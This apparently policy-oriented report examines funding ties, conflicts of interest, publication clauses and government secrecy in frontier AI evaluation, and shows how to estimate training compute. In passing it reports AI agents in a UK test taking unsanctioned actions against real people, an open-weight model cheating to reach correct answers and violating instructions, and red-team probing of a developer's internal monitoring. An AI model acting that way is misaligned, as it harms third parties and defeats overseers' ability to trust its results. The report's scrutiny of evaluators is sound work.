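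Epoch AI also has an indirect tie to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to profit personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. If a ministry asked Epoch AI about a rule that would cost Anthropic money, this tie would be worth recording, although it is weaker than Epoch AI's own dealings with developers.

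Epoch AI has worked with four of the leading AI companies. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and in 2026 paid for further work on it. Google DeepMind has been a client or partner in each period since 2024/25, most recently for a test of its AI "co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. xAI had models evaluated in 2025, and Anthropic was the client for a small pilot benchmark in 2024. Having several rival clients is some protection, since Epoch AI has no obvious reason to favour one of them, but it doesn't help much when the rivals want the same thing, such as a lighter rule for all of them.

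Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It argues that gains would give it more to spend if AI advances fast, which is when its work would matter most. This makes sense as a hedge, but it gives Epoch AI a financial stake in the industry it measures, and investors read its figures. Its list of funders does not include the companies it invests in or the amounts. A ministry could ask for both before commissioning work on chips or data centres.

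The fourth question is about people, and Epoch AI's former staff have ties in opposite directions. Co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to create the safety tester Apollo Research. Another co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for automating people's work. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) presents these departures as a natural result of hiring people who disagree about AI, and they count against the idea that the staff share one ideology. They are less reassuring about money, because a start-up like Mechanize makes something developers would want to buy, and Epoch AI says it may sell departing staff the rights to work they did there.

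### FrontierMath

Epoch AI did worst on the fifth question. While it was building FrontierMath, it told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they explicitly asked. OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the problems. Epoch AI has said it was a mistake not to tell contributors, and acknowledges that the exclusive access "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

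Earlier disclosure would have let mathematicians decline to write problems for OpenAI and let readers treat OpenAI's scores with more care. It would not have made those scores comparable with competitors' scores, because OpenAI could have trained on the problems or just learned which kinds to practise. Even if OpenAI did neither, a competitor would have grounds to doubt the result.

Epoch AI changed its rules on both points. It now plans to tell every contributor who is funding the work, and not to release a benchmark without naming the funders. For future benchmarks, it has committed to keeping ownership and offering developers equal access, either by publishing the problems or by giving any company structured access for a fee. Equal access matters more than disclosure because it removes an advantage that disclosure would only reveal. But charging for access would make every developer that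 buys it a paying client, and Epoch AI would have to disclose those payments too.

An official could not have found the OpenAI tie on public pages at the time, and the contributors who knew about it had learned of it by asking. A department should therefore put the five questions to the supplier directly and get written answers, even when the supplier's website looks complete.

### Refusing developers' money, capping it or charging in full

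Besides refusing developers' fees, METR turns down donations made by frontier-company employees or at their direction, since these would be an obvious way around the rule. Even with these limits, METR received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page, but few other groups could raise that much. METR names many of its donors but does not list what each gave, so readers cannot repeat the Epoch AI calculation for it.

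METR does without fees, but it still depends on companies for access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined internal models and confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says that its need for good relations with these companies affected the design of the exercise and some smaller judgement calls. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". METR stands by its conclusions, but given these choices, officials can treat a criticism of a company in the report as good evidence and the absence of criticism as weaker evidence.

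FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* sets out a consulting policy that limits revenue from for-profit developers, or from charities acting for them, to 10% of FAR.AI's total annual revenue. FAR.AI charges these clients market rates where practical. It promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue they provide and to state in its publications when paid consulting informed the research.

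This kind of cap protects the organisation better than it protects any particular project. If FAR.AI took in $10 million in a year, a single developer could pay it $1 million and be the only funder of the study an official is reading. Still, FAR.AI could survive losing a tenth of its income, so it has room to refuse a client. FAR.AI says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish. But non-disclosure agreements often stop it from commenting publicly on its consulting work, so outsiders may see some of its ties only as a percentage of its income.

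Apollo Research generally charges its clients a fair market price. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that testers in established industries charge for their work and AI evaluators should too. To limit the resulting conflicts of interest, it refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it tests or expects to test. Anyone with a financial interest in a company is excluded from its evaluation.

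These rules block the crudest pressures, but a developer that disliked one report could still hire someone else for the next. Koivula and Tlaie describe the same danger in financial auditing, where research has found that such incentives bias auditors towards management's view. Apollo's approach could support many testers without relying on a few rich donors. But for a government about to regulate the developers, METR's refusal or FAR.AI's cap is easier to defend, provided the department also asks what access the group would lose if it fell out with a company.

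### The dispute over effective altruism

In September 2026, arguments about funding and personal ties became a fight between the White House and the AI safety field. The Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI, as Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Many of its supporters prioritize preventing catastrophes from AI, and its donors have funded much of the field that studies such catastrophes.

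Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing measurement groups were too close to the top AI companies. Critics singled out individuals at METR for their ties to effective altruism and to those companies. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also moved to METR.

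METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Both points are relevant, but neither shows whether Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the seat during the investigation, which an outsider would want to know.

*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, compares AI evaluators to the researchers who studied disinformation on social media. It accuses the evaluators of being a partisan class posing as neutral experts, and calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator. Much of its case against METR consists of the METR chief executive's opinions on subjects such as open borders, which have no bearing on whether a test is sound.

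Anyone can check the remark about Anthropic against METR's updates. Those from October 2025 to November 2026 include seven assessments of Anthropic's models, reports or systems, three of OpenAI's, and none solely about Google or Meta. METR does work with Anthropic more than with the others. Anthropic may find METR congenial, or it may just give outsiders access more often. Some of the findings have been unflattering. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

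Complaints about a group's ideology and about its company ties imply opposite errors. Someone who fears a catastrophe might make a model look more dangerous than it is, while someone who depends on a developer might make it look safer. An official who hears both complaints about the same group should ask whether it is accused of overstating the danger or understating it. Sometimes, though, both pressures push in the same direction. A finding that a model is extraordinarily capable suits both a worried researcher and a developer that wants to sell the model, so high capability scores probably need more checking than either complaint alone would suggest.

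Bak-Coleman's argument is better than the politicians' because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator had an environmental name. The comparison is fair for public trust but less fair as a prediction of bias, because a donor who wants AI developers restrained has different aims from an oil company that wants to be left alone. However, Moskovitz's charity holds a stake in a developer while funding people who study the risks.

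The Washington Examiner investigated the same network's ties to AI policy rather than to measurement. Between 2019 and 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, then joined the Biden White House and brought in a senior colleague, Benjamin Buchanan, who helped shape the restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic later urged the next administration to keep them. Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that such appointments let technology companies steer policy from inside government. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner concedes that donors often back people who already agree with them, so the policy's match with Anthropic's wishes proves little. But a government that draws its experts from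 one donor's grantees will still hear some views more often than others.

### Christiano and Burns

Christiano's career shows how hard these ties are to avoid. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as an in-house evaluation team before becoming independent in 2023. In 2024, when he was about to join the new US AI Safety Institute at NIST, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign, citing two anonymous sources. According to the report, staff feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that managers had rushed the appointment through without telling staff.

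Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Kaushik also understood the staff's unease, since NIST was used to measuring well-defined things and now had to assess hypothetical risks. The objection to Christiano's beliefs was weak unless someone could point to a judgement those beliefs had distorted. The complaint about the hiring process, if true, was stronger, because an open competition might have shown sceptical colleagues that Christiano was the best candidate.

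Christiano took the job. In September 2026, while a senior technical adviser at the centre that succeeded the institute, he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This is about as strict as a recusal can be, and it keeps one of the centre's most experienced people out of its main business, evaluating models. NIST's staff had worried about his philosophy in 2024, but the board seat limited his work for the centre far more than his philosophy did.

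In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the US centre. It dropped him within days, before he had to recuse himself from anything. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he was already being inducted when the department changed its mind. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

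The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, so its reason is unknown. Someone who had just left a leading developer would have been in charge of testing all of them, which raised a real conflict-of-interest question. If that was the department's concern, it could have published recusal terms or explained why no recusal would be enough. It may instead have been reacting to Anthropic's quarrel with the government, in which case the decision had nothing to do with impartial testing. Without an explanation, future candidates cannot tell which kinds of past jobs would disqualify them.

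AI companies and safety officials answer such complaints by saying that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is largely true. People who have trained frontier models know where the weaknesses are, and a government that refused to hire anyone with such experience would get worse tests. That justifies letting them work on evaluations, but it doesn't justify letting them decide alone what the results mean. Statisticians, biologists and security specialists from outside the field are not in short supply, and they can check much of the work.

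### Remedies

Groups can start with disclosure, which takes little effort. It lets readers discount a finding but doesn't remove the conflict, and it helps only if the group answers the right questions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Its employment question covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

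Bak-Coleman gives two examples, both drawn from METR's own disclosures. In a METR assessment of Anthropic published in November, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, because the question doesn't cover job talks. An earlier METR report covering OpenAI credited a contributor who had recently left the company, but didn't list this in the checklist. METR seems to have volunteered more than the checklist required. Asking about employment in the past four years and any current job talks would easily close both gaps.

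Recusal goes further than disclosure by taking the conflicted person off the work. Apollo Research applies it to financial interests. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a milder version, in which a panel member with a tie to a relevant company, including a competitor, may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could do the same by having someone who had just left OpenAI explain how its systems work while others wrote the conclusions. The project would keep most of that person's expertise. But recusal can't fix a conflict the whole organisation shares. If a group fears losing access to a developer's models, all its staff have the same reason to be careful about criticising that developer.

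Having several funders makes it easier for a group to survive the loss of one. Besides UK AISI, METR's donors include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, so it looks better able than Epoch AI to withstand such a loss. But a group with many donors can be less independent than it appears if those donors share advisers, beliefs or investments. The Survival & Flourishing Fund has supported both METR and Epoch AI, so a department that wants two independent opinions should check whether its suppliers share funders, as well as whether each has many.

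In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to pay for tests of developers' models. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to select and pay the assessors, so no company could use its own money to reward a favorable report or punish a harsh one. Their example of the problem is Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of its fraud. Tlaie wrote this while a fellow at SaferAI, the kind of group such a fund might pay.

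The fund would work well against the influence of pay from individual companies, but less well against the influence of the industry as a whole. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, to set it up and provide the first money. If the companies all disliked strict testing, they could cut their contributions together. Assessors would also still need access to models and might still hope for jobs at the companies. To limit this remaining pressure, Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors and giving them a protected way to report interference, though each new team would have to learn a developer's systems from the beginning.

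The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, with the government overseeing the auditors. Fees from companies that opted in would pay for the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit. The assignment matters most because developers now generally choose who examines them. For instance, OpenAI chose the four outside assessors it signed agreements with in November 2026, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), who describes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks they were good choices.

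Another of the four was Goodfire, a company in which Anthropic invested in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could go ahead with the work. A clearinghouse could assign a different group instead. It could also refuse accreditation to a group that hides its ties, which readers cannot do.

The weak point is that developers opt in, so one with something to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law penalised it for doing so. With a clearinghouse, some of the pressure on measurement groups would also come from politicians instead of companies. According to the federation's own memo, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, and the staff of the US testing centre already report informally to the White House. An administration that disliked effective altruism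 could deny accreditation to any group with the wrong donors. The law would have to allow refusals only for incompetence or specific conflicts of interest, and let groups appeal to a court.

The fund and the clearinghouse are both designed for audits of developers' models. They would do little about a ministry's contract with Epoch AI for estimates of training compute, because the ministry already chooses and pays the supplier. To protect itself, the ministry can write the contract to require the supplier to list fees from affected companies over the past four years, declare relevant shareholdings, and report any job talks that begin during the work.

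## Agreeing what may be published, and what happens when findings are withheld

A contract that lists a supplier's ties should also set out what the supplier may publish. The two sides should agree on this before the work starts, when neither knows whether the result will please the client and both can judge a publication rule on its merits. Once the result is in, the client will look for reasons to delay an awkward finding, and the supplier will want to rush out a striking one. The contract needs to cover who owns the data and tools, who may edit the text, how long the client may review it, what stays secret, and whether the supplier may publish a finding the client dislikes.

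### The clauses

Ownership determines who can use a test after the contract ends. Since FrontierMath, Epoch AI has wanted to keep ownership of the benchmarks it builds. FAR.AI is more flexible, and its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, allows it to assign the intellectual property in contracted work to the client. A client that owns a test can stop the group from running it on next year's models, which would prevent anyone outside the client from following the trend. A government could avoid this by owning the new questions and licensing the group to keep using them. The contract should also let the group keep ownership of its existing data. Otherwise, a ministry that added ten confidential estimates to a public database of hundreds of models might claim a say over the whole database.

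Epoch AI makes it a condition that it has full editorial independence over whatever it can publish. This protects the wording of a report but not its release, so a client could keep the promise and still block publication. A group therefore needs the right to release its findings as well as the right to word them.

Officials should be able to read a draft before publication, since they may catch an error or a detail that identifies a company. But a review without a deadline lets an official block publication by not replying. A safer clause would allow, say, 20 working days, limit objections to factual errors and listed kinds of confidential information, and let the group publish if it hears nothing. Even a fixed period can be too long. If the strongest models go through three generations a year, as Lord Tarassenko told the Lords, a 60-day review lasts about half a generation.

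FAR.AI has the more useful published rule on unwelcome findings. It may withhold a result to prevent a clear safety harm, such as revealing a vulnerability before anyone has patched it, but not to protect a particular company from competitive harm. A government contract could adopt the same safety exception and rule out political embarrassment as a reason to withhold results. The client would then have to explain what damage publication would do, which is much harder than explaining why it would be inconvenient.

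FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish insights that don't disclose confidential information. How much it can publish depends on how the contract defines "confidential". If the definition covers everything the group learns during the work, it can publish nothing under this right. But FAR.AI will never sign an agreement that jeopardises its freedom to comment on publicly available models. So even if it can't discuss a model it tested before release, it can test the released version and publish that result.

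Epoch AI has been warier of such agreements. In 2025 it was considering whether to test models for AI companies before release. It expected to learn a lot, but worried that non-disclosure agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned. Contract wording can't remove this trade-off. A group that accepts any terms will see more unreleased models than one that insists on publishing everything, but it won't be able to share much of what it learns.

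If a minister quotes a confidential study in public, the agreement should also allow the group to publish the passage around the quotation, including its caveats. This is a very small concession for the client. Without it, a government can use the group's reputation to support a claim while withholding the reasons to doubt it.

### Why keep anything secret?

There are four common reasons for secrecy, and they justify holding back different things for different lengths of time.

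| Reason | What a group might hold back | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Working attacks, dangerous laboratory steps | When someone fixes the flaw; for some biology, perhaps never |
| Leaked test questions | Questions and answers | When the group retires the test |
| Company secrets | Design details, scores of unreleased models | For scores, usually when the model comes out |
| Unfinished policy | The options a ministry is comparing | When the ministry announces its decision |

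A new NIST testing programme, AITE, should make it harder for developers to train on the test questions. NIST asks outside organisations to contribute original datasets that the public cannot access, each with a "meaningful" task (Defense One, 2026). Developers submit their models separately for testing on that data.

Policy secrets get less attention, but a measurement group that works for ministries will often handle them. Epoch AI accepts that it cannot divulge details of upcoming regulation. If a ministry asks how many developers each of two possible rules would cover, the question alone reveals what it is considering, and a company that learned of it could start lobbying or bring forward a training run. That is a reason to delay publishing the analysis until the ministry has announced its decision, but a poor reason to withhold it permanently, because the public will later want to know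 what the options would have done.

Contracts often use a single blanket confidentiality clause, which withholds too much. For example, publishing a score of 70% on a private virology test reveals none of the questions. Some scores are sensitive, however. A criminal could use a public ranking of freely downloadable models by hacking skill to choose which one to download. But network defenders could also use the ranking to learn what to prepare for, and criminals can compare the models by testing them without it, so the case for secrecy is usually weaker for scores than for methods.

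### What outsiders can check

Epoch AI says it gave two clients brief private reports on their own strategic questions and published the data it collected along the way. It studied compute trends for the British research agency ARIA, and models trained on biological sequences for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that is also one of its donors.

This would suit a ministry well. Outsiders could find a wrong number in the data, and if the ministry later adopted a rule based on training compute, they could count how many models the rule covered. But they couldn't see how the group got from the data to its answer, how strongly it stated its doubts, or whether it told the ministry what to do. Advocacy would be easiest to hide in the private memo. Publishing the memo once the ministry has made its decision would mostly solve this problem, and a group that expects publication will probably write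 more carefully.

State testers that rely on developers' goodwill tend to publish combined results. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, warns that the results come from controlled tests and are neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk. It also says that protection against misuse varies between companies, but does not say which companies do worse. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know, but if UK AISI named those companies, it might lose the access to models that it needs to report trends.

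A published average can hide how individual models performed. In July 2026 UK AISI and the American centre jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a company network. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. It doesn't name those models. If there were two, they might have reached steps 28 and 29, or one might have finished the whole attack while the other stopped at step 25. The difference would matter to someone deciding which model needs stricter safeguards.

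The EU tender goes further towards secrecy by keeping its new tests private to the Commission. As a result, neither scientists nor a developer facing a fine can check whether a test measures the danger it is supposed to. The Commission could let a second group inspect the tests under the same confidentiality terms. It could also publish its scoring procedure and some retired questions.

Software may eventually ease the problem. NIST reports that the American centre has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to analyse data without seeing it. In principle, a tester could run its questions on a developer's model inside a sealed computing environment that releases only the score, without holding the model or showing the developer the questions. Outsiders would still have to trust that the questions were good.

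Results are easiest to check when the model and the test are both public. The American centre's full report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is 21 pages long and includes appendices on its methods. The model is open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power can download it and try to reproduce much of the work. The Kimi K3 assessment includes scores on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that powers Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and researchers who doubt the scores could rerun both tests.

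### How the American centre went quiet

No contract or law ever obliged the American centre to publish. It published evaluations of individual models from time to time until officials reportedly told it to stop in 2026. It reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Between those reports, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a Moonshot AI model.

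Those models were all Chinese, and the centre was doing much more testing in private. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, which summarises a NIST press release. That month the Commerce Department announced renegotiated testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes only a handful of model evaluations, so most of the results were not public even before anyone ordered a pause.

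On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. The Commerce Department, the centre's parent, is only consulted.

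Trump's order does not mention the centre or require it to stop publishing. It tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it is unclear about who decides what is appropriate. It does not provide for telling the public.

A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The reported motive was concern that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to continue testing internally. These claims all come from unnamed sources, and the White House spokeswoman said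 only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Officials were also competing for control of AI policy. Some thought the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that by mid-June Cairncross believed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's department had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the confrontation led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. NIST's list has no evaluation of either model, so outsiders had no published test by the centre to help them judge one of the government's most drastic actions on AI.

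On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two bodies to work together. He did not ask for the release of tests on any American model.

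The centre's director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the Commerce Department gave no reason, though Axios' sources said Fall had resigned. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed.

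In September the administration announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that Trump had already ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which explains the centre's latest name. The centre's remit still includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities. The government could publish unclassified results without declassifying them, but nothing in the remit requires it to.

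The reported plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House followed in October. The officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, so the White House was probably helping to run it before Trump signed the order. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

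That claim is too broad. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, more than a month after the reported instruction, and the joint Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. NIST's list also includes a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Since then the centre has published guidance rather than test results. In October it helped to produce ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents (gHale, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, 2026). On 24 November NIST opened a draft on uplift studies for comment (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

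Either the June instruction never covered Chinese models or officials relaxed it within weeks, and NIST has not explained which. Americans can read their government's assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but it reports the American models, which many more Americans use, only as an anonymous average.

### Is the secrecy justified?

The government's best argument for classified testing is national security. The NSA can compare a model's skills with what it knows about real attackers, which it could hardly do in public without revealing that knowledge. A classified test is also harder for a developer or a foreign government to prepare for. Even Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the evaluation of advanced cyber capabilities in itself.

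This argument is much stronger for methods than for summaries. The British and American testers reported publicly that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and that it completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot AI was days from letting anyone download the model, after which nobody could recall it. If that summary was safe to publish, a similar one ought to be safe for a model that its developer can still patch or withdraw. The government could reply that the American models are far more capable, and that scores obtained with their safeguards disabled would show a thief what is worth stealing. That might justify withholding some scores, but hardly the names of models whose average score the government has already published.

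Another assumption behind the order is that developers will share more if the government promises to keep their secrets. This is plausible because the framework is voluntary, and a company could refuse access after a harsh public report. UK AISI faces the same risk and still publishes trends, so voluntary access doesn't rule out publishing some findings.

Moving the centre's staff closer to the president might bring money and attention. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department were a practical reason for the move. That is easy to believe, given how many officials were competing to run AI policy in June. But a tester near the president is useful to the public only if someone outside the White House can see its findings. Under the reported plan, the three officials would answer to a man who had reportedly helped to silence the centre.

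No public evidence shows that officials have altered the centre's findings, as critics feared they might, but outsiders would have no way of noticing if they had. ABC News draws a comparison with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and then set standards. The comparison is imperfect, because knowing how a car crumples doesn't help anyone attack it. But publishing a crash test lets car makers dispute it and buyers act on it, which they can't do if nobody outside the government has seen the test.

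The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or part of MITRE, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

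This would be an improvement, because a second team of experts could find errors without revealing anything to an attacker. It would do less to counter political pressure, because the centres depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, and might hesitate to tell the NSA's director that a favoured company's model had failed. The public would also learn no more than it does now, unless the assessors could at least publish how often they disagreed with the agency.

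### What a group can keep public when its partner goes silent

Outside groups can keep testing whatever is already available. The security company Irregular needed no government permission to test GLM-5.3, because the model is downloadable. GLM-5.3 succeeded in some multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 30 October 2026). Epoch AI runs a public dashboard of results for publicly available models, and no ministry can withdraw the data Epoch AI has published on chips or training compute.

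The most useful precaution is to keep this public work separate from the contract. Suppose a group tests every major model on the same public benchmark each quarter, and then agrees to run a confidential version for a ministry. If the ministry does not release the confidential results, readers still have the quarterly series, which they would have lost if the group had moved all its testing into the contract.

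Having a second publisher also makes findings harder to withhold. UK AISI posted the joint Kimi K3 result on its own website, so the result would have stayed public even if the Americans had taken down their page. UK AISI has also published an embarrassing report about one of its own cyber tests, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A group that works for several governments could ask each to let any partner release the agreed summary. Some would refuse, particularly on biological weapons, but the group would know this before it started.

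Contracts should also cover changes to the client. The American centre has had two new names and a series of directors since June 2025, and the British department that commissioned Epoch AI is being broken up. If a contract requires the approval of an office that no longer exists, a finished study could wait for months while officials work out who may approve it. The contract should name a successor to that office, or let the group publish a non-sensitive summary if nobody objects by a set date. If the client withholds the results, the group should at least be free to disclose that it did the work, because readers may otherwise take its silence to mean that it found nothing wrong.

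Even with good clauses, an outside group usually tests a different system from the one the government tests. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the testers ran the American models with their safeguards disabled, while the public versions have them on. If an outsider asks the public version to write an attack and it refuses, the outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguard is hiding it. A public test might therefore give a model 20% when the government's test gives it 60%, and both could be correct. The lower score would reflect what an ordinary user can get from the model today, while the higher one would be closer to what someone could get by stealing a copy or finding a way round the safeguards.

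Developers sometimes also give outside groups this deeper access, as several did for METR's report on frontier risks, so the state's more lasting advantage is its classified intelligence. An outside group that publishes a score for a released model should say whether the safeguards were on and warn that the score may understate what the model can do without them.

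## Turning data into a statement of what AI can do

Ministers want to know what AI can do now and how quickly that is changing. Few will want to choose between a score of 20% with the safeguards on and 60% with them off. Measurement groups usually give them one of three figures: a model's training compute; its score on a capability index, which combines results from several benchmarks; or its time horizon, the length of task it completes successfully about half the time. Officials can tell how far to trust each figure if they know how the group produced it.

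### Training compute

If a developer publishes the size of its model and the amount of training data, an outsider can estimate the compute in one line:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually a short word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train the model on one token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

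Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024: 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An outsider can also start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is often less than half, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 69 days to perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B. When a developer publishes enough for both calculations, comparing them is a good way to catch mistakes.

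Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the parameter formula should count only that part. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error that developers do after the main run. If reinforcement learning used half as much compute as the main run, the formula's estimate would be a third too low.

Developers of the leading models rarely publish either number now, so outsiders have to guess from news about data centres, chip purchases and release dates. The uncertainty in these guesses builds up.

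| Input | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Peak speed per chip (operations a second) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 30% | 45% |
| Training time | 60 days | 120 days |
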